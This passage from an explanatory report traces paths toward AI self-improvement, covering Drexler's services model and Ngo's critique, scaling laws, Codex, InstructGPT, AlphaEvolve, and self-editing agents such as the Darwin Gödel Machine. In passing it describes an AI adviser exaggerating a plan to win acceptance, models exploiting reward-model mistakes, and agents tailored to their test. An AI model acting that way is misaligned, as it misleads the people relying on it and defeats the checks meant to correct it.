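Drexler also had an answer to the problem of manipulative advice, which was to score an adviser on what its plan would achieve if adopted. Suppose plan A would save a company 100 hours, but managers have only a 30% chance of accepting it. Plan B would save 50 hours and has an 80% chance. An adviser scored on the hours it actually saves expects 30 from A and 40 from B, so it does better by recommending B or by exaggerating the merits of A. Under Drexler's scoring, the adviser recommends A and gains nothing from persuasion. But Drexler conceded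 that competition could favour the wrong kind of adviser, since customers may prefer appealing advice to good advice.

He expected speed to push people out of some decisions, in areas such as financial trading and missile defence. He thought strategy was different because the stakes are higher and there is time to think. Leaders could choose from excellent options and keep their authority.

Richard Ngo, who had discussed the report with Drexler, disagreed with part of it in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's name for the model. Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system surpassed people at nearly everything, but he doubted that they would remain competitive with an integrated agent after that.

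Ngo argued that many tasks are hard to divide among services. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. It isn't clear how one service would maintain that impression and pass it to another that did the writing. Code review is hard to divide for the same reason. A service reviewing a large change must understand the program about as well as the service that wrote the change, so the company pays for the same understanding twice. Ngo expected developers to merge services that needed similar abilities. He also pointed out that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems whose parts and connections people had specified.

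Even if the parts stayed separate, something would have to combine them for each new job. That coordinator would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan over long periods, so it would closely resemble the agent Drexler hoped to do without. Ngo also doubted that executives would keep their jobs. A company has no reason to employ a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice, and it may give the combined system a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

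Rohin Shah's summary of the report, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), addresses a related worry, that a large enough set of services is one general agent. Shah notes that a group of agents, each with its own goal, need not behave as if it had a single goal. This is relevant to safety, but it doesn't answer Ngo's point about competition. Drexler saw no clear boundary between safe services and dangerous agents. He thought somebody would probably build a dangerous agent unless others actively prevented it, and that good development services would make building one easier.

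### What companies had built by 2026

In programming, agents had displaced tools that only make suggestions. They ran tests and revised their work before anyone read it, and in AI laboratories they also carried out experiments. Karnofsky's default picture was wrong about programming, the trade that matters most for link three, although his advice to remove human review step by step fairly describes how a careful company would move to agents. The commercial half of Gwern's argument held up well. The *If Anyone Builds It* website likewise says that laboratories make their models more agentic because users want it. The learning half held up less well at first, since the general ability behind these agents came largely from fixed collections of text, but practice through action became important later.

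Drexler was right that improvement would happen in research organisations. In 2026, people still set the priorities in the organisations that produced each new model, and no program produced its successor by rewriting itself. But this may partly reflect the limits of AI agents at the time, so it does not show that people will keep making the strategic decisions once AI can make better ones.

Drexler's picture of separate, specialised services fared worse. Ngo's expectation that shared abilities would end up in one system was more accurate, because a single language model can translate, summarise and write code. The company in the example can now use one model as programmer, tester and reviewer. That is cheaper than buying three services, but a reviewer that misses the same errors as the programmer is a weaker check than the independent reviewer Drexler had in mind.

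## One language model adapted to many jobs (2018–2023)

In 2018, a company that wanted software to summarise reports, translate letters and answer customers' questions usually needed a separate set of training examples for each job. OpenAI removed part of this work that year with its first GPT model, which it trained on ordinary text (pretraining) and then fine-tuned for particular tasks. But fine-tuning still typically required thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples for each task, as Brown, Mann and colleagues noted in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

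In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) called the systems of the time "narrow experts" and wanted to build "competent generalists". Their model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended.

### How predicting words teaches other tasks

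A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's parameters to give that token a higher probability. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the next token.

The text also contains demonstrations of other jobs. One page in GPT-2's training data quoted a politician in French, then gave the English version after the words "which translates as". A model predicts the English words better if it can translate, so training favours any change that improves its translation. In the same way, other pages train the model to do arithmetic, write summaries or recall facts such as the capital of Hungary.

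Radford's team put this in terms of probability. A system for one task has to estimate p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task). People can write both the task and the input as text, so the output becomes the continuation of that text. A good enough next-word predictor would therefore be able to perform every task that people can write this way.

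GPT-2 was not good enough for most of these jobs. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. The results looked like summaries but mixed up details, such as how many cars had crashed, and scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. They scored clearly worse without the "TL;DR:", so the model had learned, to some extent, that a summary should follow it. GPT-2 also answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest version of the model answered no more than 1%.

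### Scaling laws

That difference between large and small models suggested an obvious, if expensive, next step. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what a larger model would gain. Their measure was the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. For models with enough text and training time, they found

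L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and Nc is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. By the formula, an increase of that size multiplies the loss by 117^−0.076, or about 0.70. If the smaller model had a loss of 3, the larger one would have a loss of about 2.1, and the probability typically given to the right token would rise from about 5% to about 12%.

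Halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The exponent for training compute is even smaller, at 0.050, so halving the loss by adding compute would take about a million times as much. But the curve was smooth over a very wide range, so a developer could estimate the improvement before training the larger model, which is unusual in research. The curve is a fit to past experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating it as a universal theorem.

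The formula also doesn't predict which jobs a model will be able to do. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, while the full model was almost always right. A customer who needs arithmetic done might pay for the full model but would have no use for the smaller one, even though the loss changed only gradually between them.

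Kaplan's team had recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that developers were giving theirs too little text. They split the loss into three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second part shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as D, the number of training tokens, grows. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team would have increased both by a factor of about 3.2.

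To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found an error in one of the three methods behind the new rule, but their corrected version agreed with the other two. The rule also had commercial value, because a smaller model costs less to run each time a customer uses it.

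### GPT-3 and prompting with examples

Customers could adapt GPT-3 to a job without training it. In few-shot prompting, the user writes a few solved examples, adds an unsolved one and lets the model continue. A shop that wants to sort its email could paste in ten messages, each followed by the name of the right department, and then an eleventh with the name left blank. The examples make the right department the most likely next word, while the model's parameters stay the same. GPT-3 could usually take between 10 and 100 examples at once.

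Brown's team also tested GPT-3 on words they had made up. They told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3's sentence began, "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The spelling is odd, but the model had formed a past tense for a verb introduced in the prompt.

Fine-tuned models still often outperformed GPT-3. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For many products, though, a developer could use GPT-3 to build a usable first version in an afternoon.

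### Codex and GitHub Copilot

GPT-3 could write very simple programs, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe how OpenAI turned this into a real skill:

1. They took GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters that had already learned from general text.
2. They collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. After they removed files that looked machine-generated or unusable, 159 gigabytes remained.
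3. They continued the same next-token training on this code, for 100 billion tokens. The result was Codex.
4. They fine-tuned Codex again on short functions known to work correctly, which gave a version called Codex-S.

They tested these models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each problem describes what a short function should do, and the model has to write it. A computer then runs the function on several test cases, and the function must pass all of them. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems.

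| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | Not given |
| GPT-J, a general model whose training text included some code (6 billion parameters) | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| Codex (300 million) | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex (12 billion) | 28.8% | 70–72% |
| Codex-S (12 billion) | 37.7% | 77.5% |

Repeated attempts make a success more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. On one of the problems, a single attempt by Codex had a 0.5% chance of success, so a hundred attempts would have about a 39% chance of including at least one success.

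This works only if there is a way to pick out the successful attempt. HumanEval's test cases could do that, and developers later used similar automatic checks in training too. A programmer waiting for a suggestion usually has no such tests. When the researchers instead chose the attempt to which Codex-S assigned the highest probability, that attempt was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

Codex was poor at longer jobs. Its success rate fell by a factor of two or three with each step added to a chain of simple instructions, such as making text lower-case and then removing every third letter. By 2026, coding agents were writing, testing and revising whole programs, work far beyond what HumanEval measured.

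In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which used a version of Codex to suggest code as programmers typed. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, owns GitHub. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, said Codex was better than GPT-3 at coding partly because source code made up a much larger share of its training data (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). Buyers saw Copilot as a narrow tool for programmers, but it came from the same family of models as GPT-3, and OpenAI sold other versions of Codex to companies that wanted to build different coding products.

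### From predicting text to following instructions

A next-word predictor doesn't necessarily do what people ask. When researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more requests for stories. This was a reasonable prediction, since a web page with one writing exercise may well contain others.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed this behaviour in three steps:

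1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests of this kind.
2. **Comparisons.** The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the reward model expects people to prefer it about 73% of the time.
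3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model answered new requests, with the reward model supplying the scores. The researchers subtracted points when the model drifted too far from its behaviour after step 1. Otherwise it could have learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

They called the result InstructGPT, and it wrote the story about the frog. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The small model was better at applying the knowledge it had, at least to the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, though it had no more knowledge than GPT-3.

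Because OpenAI already had a product on sale, it could see which tasks customers wanted done, information that money alone could not have bought. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of these tasks. Tasks that a computer can easily mark, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question, made up only about 18%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, which concentrated on the easily marked kind, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to those versions nearly 80% of the time.

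OpenAI built ChatGPT by applying the same method to conversation. Trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form. It then fine-tuned a newer model from its GPT-3.5 series and repeated the ranking and reinforcement steps. OpenAI released the chatbot for free on 30 November 2022. It had more than a million users in less than a week, AIwire reported in *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022).

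Its answers could sound convincing but be wrong. OpenAI (2022) attributed this partly to the lack of a source of truth in this kind of reinforcement learning. The reward model had learned what people preferred, and people sometimes prefer answers that are confident but wrong.

### Why one model can cost less than many

A supplier might prefer a general model even if every customer wants something narrow. Suppose it can either build a separate tool for each market at $5 million apiece, or train one general model for $60 million and spend $0.5 million tuning it for each market.

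| Markets | Separate tools | One general model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $25 million | $62.5 million |
| 13 | $65 million | $66.5 million |
| 14 | $70 million | $67 million |
| 40 | $200 million | $80 million |

The costs are equal when 5n = 60 + 0.5n, which gives n = 13.3, so the supplier breaks even at about 13 markets.

Once the supplier has paid for the general model, it can also afford to enter smaller markets. If a market will bring in $2 million, building a $5 million tool for it would lose money, but spending $0.5 million to tune the general model would be profitable. This gives the supplier a reason to make its next model even broader, because it can cheaply enter the market for any job the model can nearly do. Sellers of expert-system shells never had this advantage, because they had to pay most of their costs again for each new field.

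Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second). Tuning it to produce the largest InstructGPT, through the demonstration and reinforcement steps, took about 65, less than 2% of that. These figures leave out the contractors' pay, but Ouyang and colleagues judged the total cost of tuning modest compared with the cost of training GPT-3.

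The example leaves out the cost of running the model, which is often lower for specialised models. If the general model costs one cent more per request than a small dedicated one, companies in a market with a billion requests a year would spend an extra $10 million a year to save $4.5 million once. A specialised model can also be the better choice when a task rarely changes and good examples are plentiful, as the SuperGLUE scores suggest. Codex with 300 million parameters solved more HumanEval problems than GPT-J, which was 20 times larger. Some jobs also depend on data that isn't text, such as the sensor readings DeepMind used to cool Google's data centres.

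Still, the best specialized model may be a general model tuned for the job. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the developers of Code Llama, a family of coding models, found that for a given budget it was better to tune the general model Llama 2 on code than to train the same design on code alone. When OpenAI trained Codex, starting from a GPT model made training faster, but the finished model was no better than one trained from scratch, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. Starting from a general model probably helps most in fields where data is scarce, which are also the fields where a separate tool is hardest to build.

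### Whether the breadth is only broad data

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that these models are general. The web contains a little of nearly everything, so a model trained on it will seem to have many abilities, but those abilities might not help with a job that the web doesn't cover. This matters for link two, which depends on skills carrying over to new jobs.

Coding results support the sceptic, because they suggest that skill in prose does not carry over freely to programming. GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of English but solved none of the programming problems in HumanEval. OpenAI made progress on them only by training Codex on a huge collection of code. GPT-3 also failed to spell words backwards, even after 100 examples, though a child could learn to do this from one or two.

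GPT-3's arithmetic, however, suggests that it was doing more than recalling answers from its training data. It got 80% of three-digit additions right, yet when Brown's team searched the training data for the 2,000 problems in the test, they found only 17. They searched for just two ways of writing each sum, so they may have missed some. But the model also often failed to carry a one, which is a typical error in doing a sum and an unlikely one in recalling an answer. Its method worked poorly on longer numbers, and it got only about 10% of five-digit sums right.

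Translation is another skill that a model learned from very little data. OpenAI had tried to remove foreign-language pages from GPT-2's training text, and only about 10 megabytes of French were left, or one part in 4,000. The model could still translate French into English, badly but better than some systems designed for the purpose. It was much worse at translating English into French, so most of the skill probably came from its knowledge of English, with the French text supplying just enough to connect the two languages. InstructGPT similarly learned to follow instructions about code and in other languages, although more than 96% of its tuning data was in English and very little of it concerned code.

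So some skill carries over, mainly to jobs that share most of their parts with something in the training data. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in a prompt or only recognised tasks from its training. By 2026 developers were buying simulated workplaces, which suggests that they did not expect training on text alone to be enough.

Partial transfer is enough for a supplier because it lowers the cost of adding the next job. AI research is a harder case because much of it involves problems nobody has solved, so there may be no examples to add.

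## AI applied to the chips, code and algorithms it runs on (2016–2026)

A program can search for new solutions to a problem as long as a computer can score its attempts. Many problems in AI development meet this condition. A computer can score a neural network by how many test pictures it labels correctly, a chip layout by how much wire it needs, and a piece of code by how long it takes to run. From 2016, researchers applied narrow optimizers to all three.

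### Network designs, chip layouts and arithmetic

Engineers usually designed a neural network's architecture by hand, choosing the number of layers, their sizes and how they connected. Zoph and Le automated these choices in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). One network, the controller, proposed a design for a second network. The system trained the second network on small photographs and measured its accuracy on photographs held back from training. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to propose designs similar to the accurate ones. The search tried 12,800 designs and led to a network that mislabelled 3.65% of the test pictures, which was competitive with the best human designs.

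This search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives the duration as two weeks, while *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days. A single GPU would have needed about 31 years by the first figure or 61 by the second. A later method, ENAS, let the candidate networks share trained parameters, so it didn't have to train each one from scratch, and it finished in about ten hours on one GPU. But human researchers thought of that shortcut. The controller could choose among network designs but could not change its own search method.

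Google applied reinforcement learning to chip floorplanning, the task of arranging blocks of circuitry on a chip so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports layouts "superior or comparable to human experts" on modern AI chips. The program produced better layouts in less time as it trained on more chips. Google later called the method AlphaChip.

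Other specialists in chip design questioned these results. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) re-examined the method for placing macros, the large blocks of a chip. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), calling the scepticism "unfounded" in the subtitle. Outsiders would struggle to settle the dispute because companies keep the designs of their newest chips secret, so independent tests have to use other designs. A program that learns from practice will also do worse if testers give it less practice.

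Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and DeepMind used AI to look for ways to do this with fewer steps. The school method for two 2×2 grids takes eight multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven. A 4×4 grid is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 grids, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the school method. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a descendant of the game-playing program AlphaZero, treated the search for such shortcuts as a game. It found a way to multiply 4×4 grids with fewer than 49 multiplications, but only in binary arithmetic.

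AlphaDev followed in 2023, searching for short sequences of machine instructions that sort a few numbers. Programmers added its routines to a widely used C++ library. Both systems found solutions that experts had missed, but DeepMind had to design a new game for each kind of problem.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced a more general optimizer. AlphaEvolve uses language models to edit ordinary programs, so it can work on anything that a person can write as code and score automatically. It works as follows:

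1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any attempt.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini models propose changes. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better suggestions.
4. AlphaEvolve runs each changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
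5. The best correct programs go into a database, from which the next round draws.

The database keeps top-scoring programs along with others that vary in features such as length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A slow program may contain an idea that becomes useful after two more changes, and a search that kept only the best program so far would lose that idea.

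Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several improvements to Google's own computing. The system found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute, and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip. It also found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. On a set of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

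The training gain is the most relevant to link four, because AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it runs on, but the gain was small. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if this cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of that time. Even a kernel that took no time to run could have saved no more than that 5%.

A 1% saving in training time does not by itself start a runaway loop. Suppose a training run takes 100 days and each new model finds another 1% saving. Halving the training time would take 69 successive runs, lasting almost 14 years in total. The developer could instead keep training for the full 100 days and use the saved time for extra computation. By the scaling law for compute in the previous section, 1% more compute lowers the model's loss by about 0.05%. That is unlikely to make the next model noticeably better at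 finding savings, and the easiest savings will already have been found.

AlphaEvolve may matter more for the human time it saves. Google DeepMind says that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If engineers use the saved time to try other ideas, the effect on research could be much larger than 1%, though harder to measure.

AlphaEvolve searches for solutions automatically, but people still have to use their judgement to define the problem and write the evaluator. Google DeepMind's team set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for by looking at the results.

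By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve in the design of its next TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google Cloud also offers the system to other businesses. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4%, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. A company that wants shorter delivery routes can therefore help fund a tool that also improves AI chips.

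OpenAI has also applied AI to chip design. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI puts the improvement at up to about 14% in power, performance and area, the standard measures of a chip design. That figure is an upper limit and doesn't show the typical gain. Better chips are also slow to benefit AI, because factories must make them and data centres must install them before any model can run on them.

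### From proof to experiment

A program could also rewrite its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with one part that works on its task and another that searches for provably better versions of its code. The program starts with a formal description of its hardware, its code, the available information about its surroundings and how to measure success. It switches to a new version when the second part finds a proof that switching now would bring more expected success than keeping the old one. The switch may replace the proof searcher too.

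The proof must show that switching to the new code now is better than keeping the old code and searching further, which could find something better later. This prevents the program from getting stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

The Gödel machine's weakness is that it has to ignore any improvement it can't prove beneficial. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, and the claim that a particular rewrite is useful could be one of them. In practice, even ordinary changes are hard to prove useful. If a programmer gives a coding agent a tool for running tests, the tool may help, or it may lead the agent's language model to make more mistakes. No known set of axioms settles which, so the programmer would simply try it.

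Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took that approach. Their system edits its own scaffold, the code around a language model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and determines how it goes about a task. It started with one simple coding agent, which had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. It picked an agent from its archive, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants.
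2. That agent read the records of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tested the copy on programming tasks, starting with ten and giving more to the promising ones.
4. If the copy could still edit code, it joined the archive.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, with tests to check each repair. The first agent solved 20% and the best later one 50%. The changes were sensible and rather ordinary, such as viewing part of a file when the whole wasn't needed, or making several attempts at a repair and picking the best. These changes still helped when the researchers put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside the scaffold. It solved 19% of the tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one.

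The archive mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. A system that always discarded the weaker version would have abandoned the line that led to it.

### What the 2026 systems change

AIDE² edits the scaffold of an agent that does AI research, which brings it closer to link three. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each version the same budget for tasks such as training a model or improving another agent's instructions. Each version received one set of scores while it worked, and the system graded it on separate data. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 changes and accepted seven. On four sets of tasks not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat one that the company's engineers had developed over two years. One accepted change replaced the agent's growing history with a short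 summary, which left more of the budget for experiments.

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) present ELITE, a system designed to avoid running all these tests. ELITE writes seven modified versions of a coding agent. A language model then reads the code of all seven, judges which features would work together and combines those features in one new agent. In one case, ELITE combined a version that had learned to read a command's full output with another that detected whether the command had failed. ELITE checks that the new agent runs properly but doesn't score it on any tasks before starting the next round.

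Two other groups went beyond the scaffold to the model's weights, or parameters. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion parameters inspect its weights, write code to alter them and test the result, but blocked any form of training. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Before the edit, the model often failed to stop, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. The edit made this less common, so at least part of the gain probably came from finishing more answers rather than from better reasoning. Smaller models in the same family did worse, and one with 9 billion parameters submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

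*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a system in which each edited model writes the next edit. Each round produces eight candidates, and the system keeps the one that scores highest on 500 hidden problems, provided it beats the current model. Five rounds raised accuracy on those problems by 2.50 percentage points. Some of that gain was luck, because choosing the highest of eight scores favors candidates that happened to do well on those problems. On 500 other problems, the gain was 1.45 points, or about 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

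| System | Part that changes | What makes the next change | Results of later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold of a coding agent | An agent from the archive, often an improved one | Gains continued over 80 rounds, with setbacks |
| AIDE² | Scaffold of a research agent | A separate agent built by people | Accepted changes came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85 |
| ELITE | Scaffold of a coding agent | The same model, working from the latest code | In one run, the first accepted change added 21.7 points and the next four added 5.0 in total |
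| Fan and colleagues' model | Its own weights | The original, unedited model | Sessions did not build on each other, and five of the first eight ended with no edit |
| SelfWrite | Its own weights | The edited model | +1.20, +0.50, +0.10, +0.70 and 0.00 points |

Later rounds often helped, but none of these systems shows gains that grow from round to round. In the main AIDE² run, one agent that never changed did all the editing, and the improved agents were only what it edited. The run was therefore a series of improvements rather than a loop. It would not pass the test of recursion given at the start of the report, which is whether removing one round's gain makes the next round go worse.

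The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to passing. Its developers ran a second version in which the original agent made every change, and that version's gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. Srikanth's team ran a similar test, giving the editing job to an agent AIDE² had discovered. In three runs of 50 steps, it brought the grade to an average of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent. The discovered agent got near its final level in about half as many steps, but the runs varied so much that the team called the comparison inconclusive. More runs would have made the test stronger but were too expensive.

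### The cost of checking

Much of that expense comes from testing. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) counted the tokens that six methods used on sequences of about a hundred programming and computer tasks. It defined the "RSI tax" as the tokens used to improve the agent rather than to do the tasks. For the three most elaborate methods, checking whether changes worked took between 74.8% and 93.6% of this tax. In one case, the method EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-test versions it already had and 182 million to do the tasks.

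A much simpler method was at least as accurate as the three elaborate ones and used 65.6–71.0% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, a model looked at its failures and revised one short page of notes without testing them. It then read the notes before each new task.

Large companies can spread the overhead of improvement over more tasks than this experiment allowed. Another of the elaborate methods, Meta-Harness, used 578 million tokens on improvement over 89 tasks, or 6.5 million per task, when doing a task took about 2 million. If a company found the same improvement once and used it for a million tasks, the overhead would be 578 tokens per task. The overhead is therefore much smaller for a developer that ships each improvement to every user than for an agent that improves itself for a single user.

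An ELITE run cost about $8, compared with $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine using the same language model, and raised the average score on a 60-task set from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, but it had used those 60 tasks to choose its agents. On a different set, its score fell from 64.0% to 63.3%, while ELITE's rose to 73.3%. Selecting agents by their score can tailor them to the particular test. This doesn't always happen, since the agent from the original SWE-bench run also did about twice as well as its ancestor on a separate set of problems.

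ELITE still depends on automatic checks. When Ren's team removed the checks that ensured each new agent ran properly, the average score was 59.4%, slightly below where it had started. ELITE also doesn't measure performance as it goes, so it can't detect when a change has made the agent worse, which happened twice in the run the team analysed.

### What the systems cannot score or change

The other systems depend on frequent, reliable scores. Many decisions that people still make in AI laboratories, such as which research direction should get next month's compute, can't be scored this way. It may take months to learn whether a choice was good, and even then nobody knows what the alternative would have produced. AIDE² could try 99 changes in eight days because it graded each one quickly. If each grade took a month, the same run would last more than eight years.

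Most of these systems also leave the model itself unchanged. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that rewriting the scaffold can improve an agent for some time, but that a fixed model must eventually limit what the agent can do. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it. Results from ELITE are only loosely consistent with such a limit. ELITE added 25.6 points to a simple agent running on a cheap model, and 11.7 points to an established agent running on the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, where less was left to gain.

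Even the systems that edit weights have made only small changes to a finished model. Developers get much larger gains from training, and in 2024 they began using automatic scores in training too.

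## Training on checkable problems produces working agents (2024–2026)

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a language model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning but published few details. Much of what outsiders know about the method comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later and described the training openly.

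The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs the model's code on test cases. The score depends on whether the answer is right, whereas InstructGPT's scores came from a second model's prediction of what people would prefer, which could be wrong.

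### One batch by hand

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 47, and the model makes four attempts.

| Attempt | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 | 53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Does the same, then subtracts the 6 numbers it counted twice | 47 | 1 | +1.73 |
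| 3 | Lists the numbers one by one and skips one | 46 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Subtracts the multiples of 30 instead of 15 | 50 | 0 | −0.58 |

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others in its group. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward. The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and the others get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempt 2 more likely and the rest less likely.

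Each attempt contributes its advantage multiplied by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The algorithm limits this ratio so that a single batch can't change the model too much. With a limit of 1.2, for example, attempt 2 can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so raising its probability beyond 1.2 times its old value gains nothing. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

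If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. The checker tests only the final answer, so an attempt that reached 47 by a lucky guess would get the same advantage of 1.73.

### What DeepSeek's model learned

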